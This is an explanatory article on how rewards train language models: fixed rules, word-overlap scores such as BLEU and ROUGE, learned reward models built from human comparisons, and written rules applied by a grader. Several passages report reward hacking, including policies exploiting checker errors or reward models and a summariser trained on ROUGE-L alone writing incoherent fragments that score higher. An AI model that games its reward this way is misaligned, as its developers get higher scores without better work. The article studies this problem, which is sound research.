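# Rule-based rewards and learned reward models for language-model outputs, and why rules transfer poorly between domains

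## How a reward trains a language model

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The model then has a good deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a model at this stage may continue with more quiz questions about Germany and Italy. Further training makes the model usable, and much of that training uses rewards. The model writes outputs, each output gets a number (the reward), and training makes the outputs with higher numbers more likely.

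The reward can come from a fixed program, a second model trained on human judgments, or a language model that applies requirements written in plain language. Each source fails in different cases. Fixed rules tend to work well on the kind of text they were written for and poorly on other kinds.

### From scores to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and the score its output receives the *reward*. A reward of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the training procedure needs a baseline to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the baseline by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward the policy can expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not need the second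 network. The policy writes several outputs to the same prompt, and their average reward is the baseline. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question, and the company's later reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 16.

Each output then gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Take a group of four answers to one mathematics question, the first and last of them correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, and the four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (This standard deviation divides by the number of outputs, as in the formula that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) prints. Software that divides by one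 less gets advantages of about ±0.87, with the same signs.)

Training now raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth answers and lowers it for those in the second and third. In the simplest version, every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any clumsy detour in it. To keep each step small, the procedure compares a token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit for change beyond a narrow band, typically about 20% either way according to Verma. If a token's probability was 0.10, raising it past 0.12 in that round brings no further credit. The changed policy then writes new outputs and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that learned from reward alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million scored outputs. Human readers could not score that many, so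 a program or a model has to, even when the score is meant to represent human judgment.

Only reward differences within the group affect the update. If all four answers are wrong, or all four right, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when any reward gives most of a group the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its outputs were wrong. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the policy could not yet do the task. A rare success gets a large advantage. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give advantages of about +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. A later variant, used in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward differences still affects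 the update.

The *KL penalty* lowers the training objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the policy from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

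How much protection this provides is debatable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. Developers also give the penalty very different weights, such as 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

### One problem, four scores

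This training procedure does not depend on where the reward comes from. The differences between kinds of reward show up when they score the same text. Skywork, a developer of reward models, published an example alongside two models it released in 2024. The example is a word problem with two answers. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 more, and shares what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? One answer divides 9 apples among three people and gets 3, which is correct. The other leaves Jane out, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and concludes that each person gets 4. The two answers are otherwise worded almost identically.

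| Kind of reward | What somebody must supply | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list score | A list of words | 4 | 4 |
| Answer checker | The reference answer, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward model | Comparisons between outputs | 0.56 | −8.5 |
| Written rule with a grader | A written policy and a model to apply it | Yes, if the grader is right | No, if the grader is right |

The word list here has three entries, "equally", "total" and "each", which someone might choose as signs of careful division. Both answers use these words four times. In a group of only these two answers, the advantages would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing about dividing apples. A third answer that repeated "each" ten times would score higher than both. However, the score takes almost no compute and is always the same for the same text. An overlap score is similar but takes its words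 from a reference text instead of a list.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, an answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. For computer code, a set of tests replaces the reference answer. The checker ignores the reasoning, so a correct guess scores as well as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. A checker that compares strings of characters may also treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Some developers instead use a language model to make the comparison, which is called a *model-based checker*.

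The scores in the third row come from the larger of Skywork's models, which has 27 billion parameters. A *learned reward model* like this one is a language model modified to output a single number. It was not given the answer to the apple problem. It was trained on about 80,000 pairs of outputs from public datasets, with one output in each pair marked as better, and learned to give the better outputs higher scores. In the original form of the method, people do the marking. The scores have no unit, so their scale can differ between models. Skywork's smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gives the same two answers 13.69 and −9.19. This difference doesn't matter within a group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns either pair into +1 and −1. It does matter when a developer wants to add the score to another reward or set a fixed threshold above which an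 output counts as good.

A *written rule* is a requirement in ordinary language, and the *grader* is the language model that decides whether an output meets it. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues used written rules and a grader to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). One of their rules is that a refusal should not be judgmental. Another of their statements, that the response is complete and accurate, would fit the apple problem, but it doesn't include the answer, 3, so the grader has to work out the sum or be given the result. Mu and colleagues used the probability that the grader assigned to the word "yes" as the score, so a doubtful case could score between 0 and 1.

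Most of the human labour in this case goes into the policy. Mu and colleagues started from two documents, one defining which requests count as unsafe and one setting out how the chatbot should respond to each kind, and they labelled 518 outputs by hand to tune the grader's instructions. When one sentence is not enough, developers write a *rubric*, a list of rules for scoring one output. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on models that research a question and write a long answer, every question has its own rubric. Each rule has a weight, and the grader scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on it.

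### Two meanings of "rule-based"

The literature uses "rule-based reward" in two very different senses. In DeepSeek-R1, the rules are programs. One compares the final answer with the known one or runs code against test cases, and another checks that the model has put its reasoning between the prescribed tags. DeepSeekMath similarly sorts rewards into "Rule", a judgment of whether the answer is correct, and "Model", a trained scorer. In the paper by Mu and colleagues, a rule is a sentence that a language model must interpret before an output can be scored.

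The shared name can mislead, because claims about one kind of rule-based reward do not carry over to the other. DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning tasks to keep neural networks out of the reward, whereas the OpenAI method includes one. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses both approaches but reserves "rule-based" for the programs. Its rewards for general tasks come from a model that scores each output against a rubric, which the paper classifies as a generative reward model. *Fixed rule* for the program and *written rule* for the sentence are safer terms.

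### Domains and errors

A *domain* is a kind of text or task, such as school mathematics or company filings, with its own vocabulary, conventions and standard for a good answer. In any domain, a reward makes two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad output that gets the reward, and a *false negative* is a good output that does not.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and a checker accepts 50, of which 48 are correct. The checker has produced 2 false positives and 12 false negatives. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 48 out of 50, or 0.96. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 48 out of 60, or 0.80. Both figures are needed to judge a checker, because one that accepted all 100 answers would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.60.

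Precision and recall can also diverge when the domain changes. According to Gupta and Joshi, fixed answer checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58. Such checkers therefore reject, on average, 7 to 14 of every 100 correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65 in science.

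The effect of a checker's error on the policy depends on the other rewards in the group. In the earlier example of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, if the checker rejects the last answer because of its notation, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0. That correct answer then gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones, so training makes it less likely. A false positive can do more damage. If the policy never solves a question and the checker accepts one wrong answer, that answer is the only one rewarded in its group of four and gets +1.73. If the policy can produce more answers like it, it will, and its reward will rise without its work improving, which is called *reward hacking*.

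### What is in dispute

Much of the argument over which reward to use is about transfer, or whether a score still measures the same thing in a new domain. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey by Wu (2025), holds that rewards without a trained model are usually tied to one task and generalise poorly, while developers can reuse a trained reward model across tasks. The science figures are consistent with the claim about rewards without a trained model, but the claim about reward models is less certain, because DeepSeekMath named generalisation to unfamiliar questions as something they still had to achieve.

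A reward that ranks a fixed collection of outputs well can still fail after a policy has spent thousands of training steps learning which outputs score high. The DeepSeek-R1 team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Wu also lists reward hacking among the risks of trained reward models. But Gupta and Joshi collect cases in which policies exploited fixed reward programs too, and they conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

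People also disagree about how much it matters that someone other than the developer can verify a reward. An outsider can read and rerun a program such as a word list or an answer checker. A learned reward model returns a score, such as −8.5, without a reason. Anyone can read a written rule, but only testing can show how a grader will apply it to a particular output, as Mu and colleagues did with their hand-labelled outputs.

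## Scoring text by word lists and word overlap

Researchers first scored generated text automatically because they could not get enough human readers. A translation team needs to know how each day's changes affected its system, but Papineni, Roukos and colleagues noted in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluation could take weeks or months. Summarisation had the same problem, and Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that one large evaluation of summaries took more than 3,000 hours of human effort. Both papers proposed a program that compares a system's text with one written by a person, assuming that the more similar they are, the better the system's text is.

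The case for overlap scores and word lists is largely practical. Both take little computation and give repeatable results, and anyone can read the rules. Finance researchers have used word lists to score company filings. Another argument for overlap scores is that if researchers are going to judge a system by one, they may as well train the system to improve that score directly.

### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

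BLEU starts from the share of a text's words that also occur in a reference. Repeating a common word can inflate this share. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a "translation" made up of the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in the reference "The cat is on the mat", so the share is 7/7. BLEU therefore counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, which cuts the share to 2/7. It calculates the same share for sequences of two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four values. If the text has *c* words and the reference has a larger number *r*, BLEU also multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c), so that very short outputs do not score well.

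ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words stand in between. For a reference of *m* words and an output of *n* words:

recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

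Precision and recall here are measured over the words of one output, whereas for an answer checker they are measured over a whole set of accepted and rejected answers. β sets how heavily the F-score weights recall relative to precision. When β = 1, the two count equally and the F-score is 2RP / (R + P).

Word-overlap scoring can rate a contradiction more than five times as high as a paraphrase. In one example, the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The sentence "the cat never sat on the mat" has seven words and contains all six words of the reference in order, so recall is 6/6, precision is 6/7, and the F-score is about 0.92. The sentence "a feline rested upon the rug" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only the word "the" with it, so recall and precision are both 1/6 and the F-score is about 0.17.

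Changing β or switching to BLEU does not fix this. In the summarisation contests where Lin tested ROUGE, β was so large that only recall counted, and under that setting the contradiction would score a perfect 1. BLEU penalises the extra word "never" more heavily because it breaks up several of the longer word sequences. The contradiction still gets about 0.49, while the paraphrase gets 0 because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference.

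The inventors of these scores knew that their scores misjudged single sentences. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". They intended BLEU to match human judgment only on average over a whole test collection. Across five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people, its correlation with the ratings of ten native English speakers was 0.99. Lin also compared averages for whole systems, and ROUGE's correlations with human judgment reached 0.99 for summaries of single documents. For 100-word summaries of several documents, however, ROUGE-L's correlations were only 0.49 to 0.65.

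A score needs to be more accurate when it is used as a reward, because training compares single outputs. Random errors may still cancel out over many updates, but a systematic error pushes the policy further towards whatever the score overrates with every update. This is a particular problem for ROUGE, which was later found to predict poorly which of two summaries people prefer.

### Training on the test measure

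Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook were the first to train neural text generators by reinforcement learning on overlap scores, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Such models had learned by predicting the next word of a human-written text, given the correct words before it. Ranzato and colleagues saw two problems with this. When generating text, a model has to continue from its own words, so one mistake leads to others. Researchers also graded the finished model on BLEU or ROUGE, which had played no part in its training.

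Ordinary training could not easily use these scores, because it needs a measure that changes smoothly as the model changes, and a count of matching words changes in jumps. Reinforcement learning can use them because it needs only the final score. Earlier methods had also trained systems on test scores, but they worked only for simpler, linear models or needed many samples.

The reward did not work on its own. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a model that starts from random guesses almost never writes anything that earns credit, and Ranzato and colleagues never got this version to converge. They began instead with a model that had already had ordinary next-word training. At first the reward governed only the last two or three words of each sentence, and they extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole sentence. ROUGE-2 on headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and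 BLEU on German–English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73. (Researchers usually multiply these scores by 100.)

Training on a score mainly improved that score. On the headline task, the model that Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE got a BLEU of 5.80, lower than the 8.16 of a model given only ordinary training. The one they trained on BLEU got 9.32. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reported much the same for a model that answers questions about recorded speech. Training on BLEU, METEOR (another overlap score) or one of three versions of ROUGE gave the best result on that score, usually with somewhat worse results on the others, although training on BLEU gave the best average. If all these scores measured quality well, training on one should raise the others too.

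### A hand-written reward for conversation

An overlap score compares a reply with a reference, but in conversation many different replies can be equally good. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) instead specified the qualities they wanted in a reply. Chatbots of the time often answered "I don't know" whatever the question, and two of them talking to each other could get stuck repeating "See you later". The reward had three parts, each aimed at one aspect of a good conversation.

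The first part concerns how easy a turn is to answer. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded a turn if it made those replies unlikely to follow:

r₁ = −(1/N_S) Σ (1/N_s) log p(s | a)

Here *a* is the turn the policy has just written, and *s* is one of the dull replies in the list *S*. N_S is the number of replies in the list, which is eight, and N_s is the number of tokens in *s*. A separate model with ordinary training estimates p(s | a), the probability of *s* as an answer to *a*. Suppose this model gives a four-token dull reply a probability of 0.0001 after one turn and 0.01 after another. The natural logarithms are about −9.2 and −4.6. Dividing by four and changing the sign shows that the reply adds 2.3 to the average for the first turn and 1.15 for the second, so the first turn gets the higher reward.

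The list is fixed and anyone can read it, but the score depends on a neural network's probabilities, so it is more than a keyword count. Li and colleagues hoped the network would make up for the short list by treating other dull replies much like the eight they had written down.

The second part, r₂, penalises repetition. It compares numerical representations of two consecutive turns by the same speaker and is the negative logarithm of their cosine similarity. If the turns are nearly identical, the similarity is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0. A similarity of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The third part, r₃, measures coherence by how probable the reply is given the conversation so far, and how probable the previous turn is given the reply. Without it, a policy could score well with replies that were ungrammatical or off the subject. The total is a weighted sum:

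r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Li and colleagues then had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns, starting from lines of film subtitles, and trained them on this reward. Judges compared the new chatbot with one trained only for coherence. Those who saw single replies only slightly preferred the new chatbot, by 40% to 36%, but found its replies easier to answer by 52% to 23%. For whole five-turn conversations, judges preferred the new chatbot by 72% to 12%.

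The human judgments are the strongest evidence in the paper, because one of its automatic results is partly circular. The average length of simulated conversations rose from 3.40 to 4.48 turns, but a conversation counted as over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or repeated itself, and the reward penalised similar behaviour. BLEU, an overlap score, worsened from 1.44 to 1.28. On this evidence, a hand-written reward designed for conversation matched people's preferences better than an overlap score did.

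The repetition penalty compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, so it missed longer loops. In one simulated conversation, the two speakers kept exchanging the same name and age, but neither said the same thing two turns in a row. The chatbot also sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards from people would be better.

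Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) took up that suggestion in *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Their chatbot offered a user five replies, and the user picked the best with a single keystroke or typed a better one. The chatbot learned from that choice. After 200 such exchanges with one trainer, it beat the versions without this training by 14 to 21% on three of four measures. However, the test questions were rewordings of training questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot would perform on unfamiliar topics.

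### A higher score and a worse summary

News summaries were a fairer test of overlap scores because each article came with a human-written summary. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, starting with ordinary next-word training. They then trained one version further on ROUGE-L alone and another on a combination of ROUGE-L and next-word training.

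For each article, the policy generated one summary by sampling words according to their probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. The second summary's ROUGE-L score was the baseline, much as the group's average reward is in GRPO.

Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles from the test set, without knowing which model had written it. They gave one score from 1 to 10 for readability, or how well written the summary was, and another for relevance, or how well it captured the important parts of the article.

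| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then ROUGE-L with next-word training | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three versions Paulus and colleagues compared, the one trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but produced the worst summaries. Its summaries were less relevant as well as less readable, so the higher scores did not mean they were more informative. With only the automatic scores reported, it would have looked like the best version.

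A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button shows how this happens. Its first two sentences follow the article closely and report that Button missed his 100th race for McLaren. The rest is incoherent. One sentence leaves out whom Button has out-qualified, and another contains only Lewis Hamilton's name and the word "has". The summary ends with a string of full stops with an occasional "in" or "and" between them. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the next-word model's summary of the same article.

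Together, the fragments contain 12 of the 17 words in one sentence of the human summary, which reports that Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race of the season. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it gives full credit for these words wherever they appear. ROUGE-L considers order, but Lin's definition for longer summaries pools the matches from all the sentences of the output, so words scattered over several fragments can still count toward the score. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

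The researchers had expected trouble of this kind. They had warned that a model could raise a score like ROUGE without becoming more readable or relevant, and their answer was to combine the two training objectives:

L_mixed = γ L_reward + (1 − γ) L_next-word

Each L is a loss, a quantity to be minimized in training. Because γ also corrects for a large difference in size between the two losses, its value of 0.9984 doesn't mean that the reward had nearly all the influence on training. Next-word training makes a model assign high probability to sentences like those people write, which discourages strings of stray prepositions. The combined version kept part of the gain in ROUGE and had the best human ratings, 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance.

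The ROUGE-L reward was therefore useful as long as next-word training continued alongside it to keep the summaries fluent. The version trained on ROUGE-L alone lost fluency even though it started from the same fluent model. Next-word training did less to keep the summaries accurate. The combined model's summary of the Button article reads much better, but it describes Button as somebody's team-mate in 11 races in Bahrain, whereas the 11 races in the article concern Hamilton and Rosberg.

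Later work with a stronger model confirmed that results depended heavily on this protection. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) trained PEGASUS, a large pretrained summarisation model, on nine datasets with ROUGE-L as the reward, and tried five ways of weighting that reward against next-word training. On the full CNN and Daily Mail data, ROUGE-1 was 35.56 when next-word training had 90% of the weight and 3.50 when it had 10%. The 90% setting worked best on eight of the nine datasets.

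Unlike in the 2017 failure, the score collapsed too. Training had broken down, and the policy had not found a way to exploit ROUGE. In shorter runs on 1,000 examples, the weighting made little difference for the same news articles (40.98 against 40.30), so the damage seems to build up with longer training. With a suitable weighting and two refined training methods, Parnell and colleagues improved results on most datasets, usually by less than one ROUGE-1 point. They still concluded that ROUGE as a reward "does not easily translate into improved performance".

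### Overlap scores with newer models

Researchers returned to overlap scores in 2025, when strong language models could write reference texts for almost any request. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on 889 requests for which users of a public chatbot site had compared two answers. With five model-written references per request, BLEU's ranking matched the users' preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork and 65.1% for a rule that always picked the longer answer.

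Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from a leading model of the time gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a very small model gave only 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different.

BLEU also worked as a training reward. When Chang and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 requests, the model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the Skywork reward model instead raised it to 45.9. The reward model also gave better results when training a smaller model, while BLEU did slightly better with a third model. BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute.

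Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, got the opposite result with ROUGE-L. They took models that already followed instructions, trained them to write longer answers, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. Training on ROUGE-L lowered the average rating from 3.59 to 3.37 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on a learned reward model raised the ratings to 3.99 and 3.79, although part of that gain may reflect GPT-4's preference for long answers.

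The quality of the reference texts probably explains much of the disagreement. Both groups also trained models to imitate the references. In the BLEU study, imitation improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.3 to 40.0. In the ROUGE-L study, it made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse, lowering its score from 3.59 to 2.59. This suggests that the model already wrote better answers than the references, at least by GPT-4's standards. Rewarding overlap with such references trains a policy to write worse text.

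Poor references are only part of the explanation. Li, Chang and colleagues also built PrefBERT, a small model trained on human and model-written quality ratings. It compares an output with the same references but does not require matching words. With PrefBERT as the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's rating rose to 3.98.

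## Learning the reward from human comparisons

The case for learned rewards is that people can often tell which of two outputs is better without being able to state the rule they are using, so developers should collect their choices and train a model to predict them. For example, anyone comparing the two summaries of the Jenson Button article can tell that the one ending in a string of full stops is worse, even without a definition of a good summary.

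In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) gave an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a film. "Nah, let's do something active" is a sensible reply, but it shares no words with the reference reply, which welcomes the idea. The same reply would make no sense if the first speaker had asked about good films. To judge both cases correctly, a rule would have to account for the meaning of the reply and of the conversation before it. Lowe and colleagues instead collected human ratings of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations and trained a network on most of them. On replies kept out of training, the network's scores correlated at 0.44 with the human ratings, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE and 0.12 for a version of BLEU.

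Choosing between two outputs is also easier for people than writing rules or example answers. Rule writers have to foresee outputs that don't exist yet, and people writing example answers have to be able to do the task well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) expected learned rewards to scale better than imitation for tasks where good examples take a lot of skill or time to write. Comparisons still require people who can judge the outputs, and the paper named tasks where people can't easily do so as an open problem.

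The method in its present form came from work on games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained programs on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour, with feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models that continued a text in a given style or summarised one. OpenAI then extended it to a broad range of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

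### From choices to a score

Developers first show people a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and record which one they choose.

They then build the reward model out of a language model. Inside a language model, the prompt and output become a long list of numbers called a *hidden representation*, which the last part of the network normally uses to predict the next token. The developers replace that last part with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score, r. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the rest of the network too, so that the scores fit people's choices under this formula:

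P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(the chosen output preferred to the other)

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and the person chose A. The gap is 1, so the probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person had chosen B, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

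| Score of chosen output minus score of the other | Probability of the choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, which equals 1 minus the probability. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

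The formula predicts people's choices only from the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Skywork's larger model gave the two answers to the apple problem 0.56 and −8.5. That gap of about 9 amounts to a prediction that people would choose the correct answer 9,999 times in 10,000.

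When people disagree, the formula produces a smaller gap between the scores. If 70 of 100 people choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85. The scores can't show whether the other 30 were careless or wanted something different from a summary.

The last step is to train the policy against r. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO and built the KL penalty into the reward:

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

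Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a particular summary, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty lowers the summary's reward by 2.3β. The penalty keeps some variety in the outputs. It also keeps them similar to those the reward model was trained on, which matters because nobody has checked r on any others.

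### Ratings of 2,500 news summaries

Before building a new reward, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how poorly the old one performed on individual summaries in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had one human-written summary and four generated by computer systems, including two of the models from Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1.

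Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of the five summaries of the same text. ROUGE-L identified good summaries with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.43, and its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.27. BLEU, METEOR and two scores that compared numerical representations of the texts did little better, all with precision and recall below 0.50.

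The learned reward took only the article and the summary as input. BERT, a pretrained language model, turned both into lists of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer turned those into a score. Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network, because 2,500 summaries was a small dataset for retraining BERT. They trained one version to predict the rating itself and another to compare the five summaries of each article in pairs, using the pairwise loss above. The pairwise version did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.49. On articles outside its training data, its precision was 0.56 and its recall was 0.61.

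The learned reward is clearly better than ROUGE but still poor at identifying good summaries, since 44 of every 100 that it picked out as good were not. Even so, it was good enough to improve training. Böhm and colleagues used a summariser that picks sentences from an article and then rewrites them. They trained the picking part once with the original ROUGE reward and once with the learned one, and three people compared the results for 20 articles.

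| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating (1 to 3) | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

Part of the difference came from repetition. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from Böhm and colleagues' version. Twenty articles is a small sample, and the two versions differed in more than the reward, because Böhm and colleagues also made theirs stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference summary.

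In a second experiment, a different summariser trained on the learned reward got an average rating of 2.52 on 30 articles, ahead of two earlier systems with 2.27 and 1.66. This is weaker evidence about the reward, because the three systems were built differently. The top-rated system also got a hand-set bonus of 0.5 for each sentence it took from the article's first three, so a fixed rule still influenced its summaries.

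### From Reddit posts to news

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a much larger scale. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. In earlier work at OpenAI, paid labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

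The main test measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the learned reward 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better still. Labelers also rated its summaries on a seven-point scale and gave the top score to 45% of them, compared with 23% of the authors' own.

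Length accounts for some of this result. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models came to write the longest ones allowed. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate from 70% to 65%. The human summaries were also written by Reddit users about their own posts, so beating them does not show that a model can beat a skilled editor. The researchers lacked the resources to spend the same thousands of hours of labour writing good examples for a model to imitate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the comparisons and how much from the careful human work.

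The reward model detected differences in summary quality that an overlap score would miss. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. ROUGE-1 would give both versions the same score because it ignores word order. The reward model did worst on edits that made a summary shorter. It scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, so it had learned the labelers' preference for longer summaries.

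Stiennon and colleagues then gave their Reddit-trained models CNN and Daily Mail articles to summarise, without training them on news. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well in human ratings as a model of the same size trained on the human-written news summaries, although its own summaries were about half as long. A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries did much worse on the same articles. The reward model also transferred to news. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, and labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

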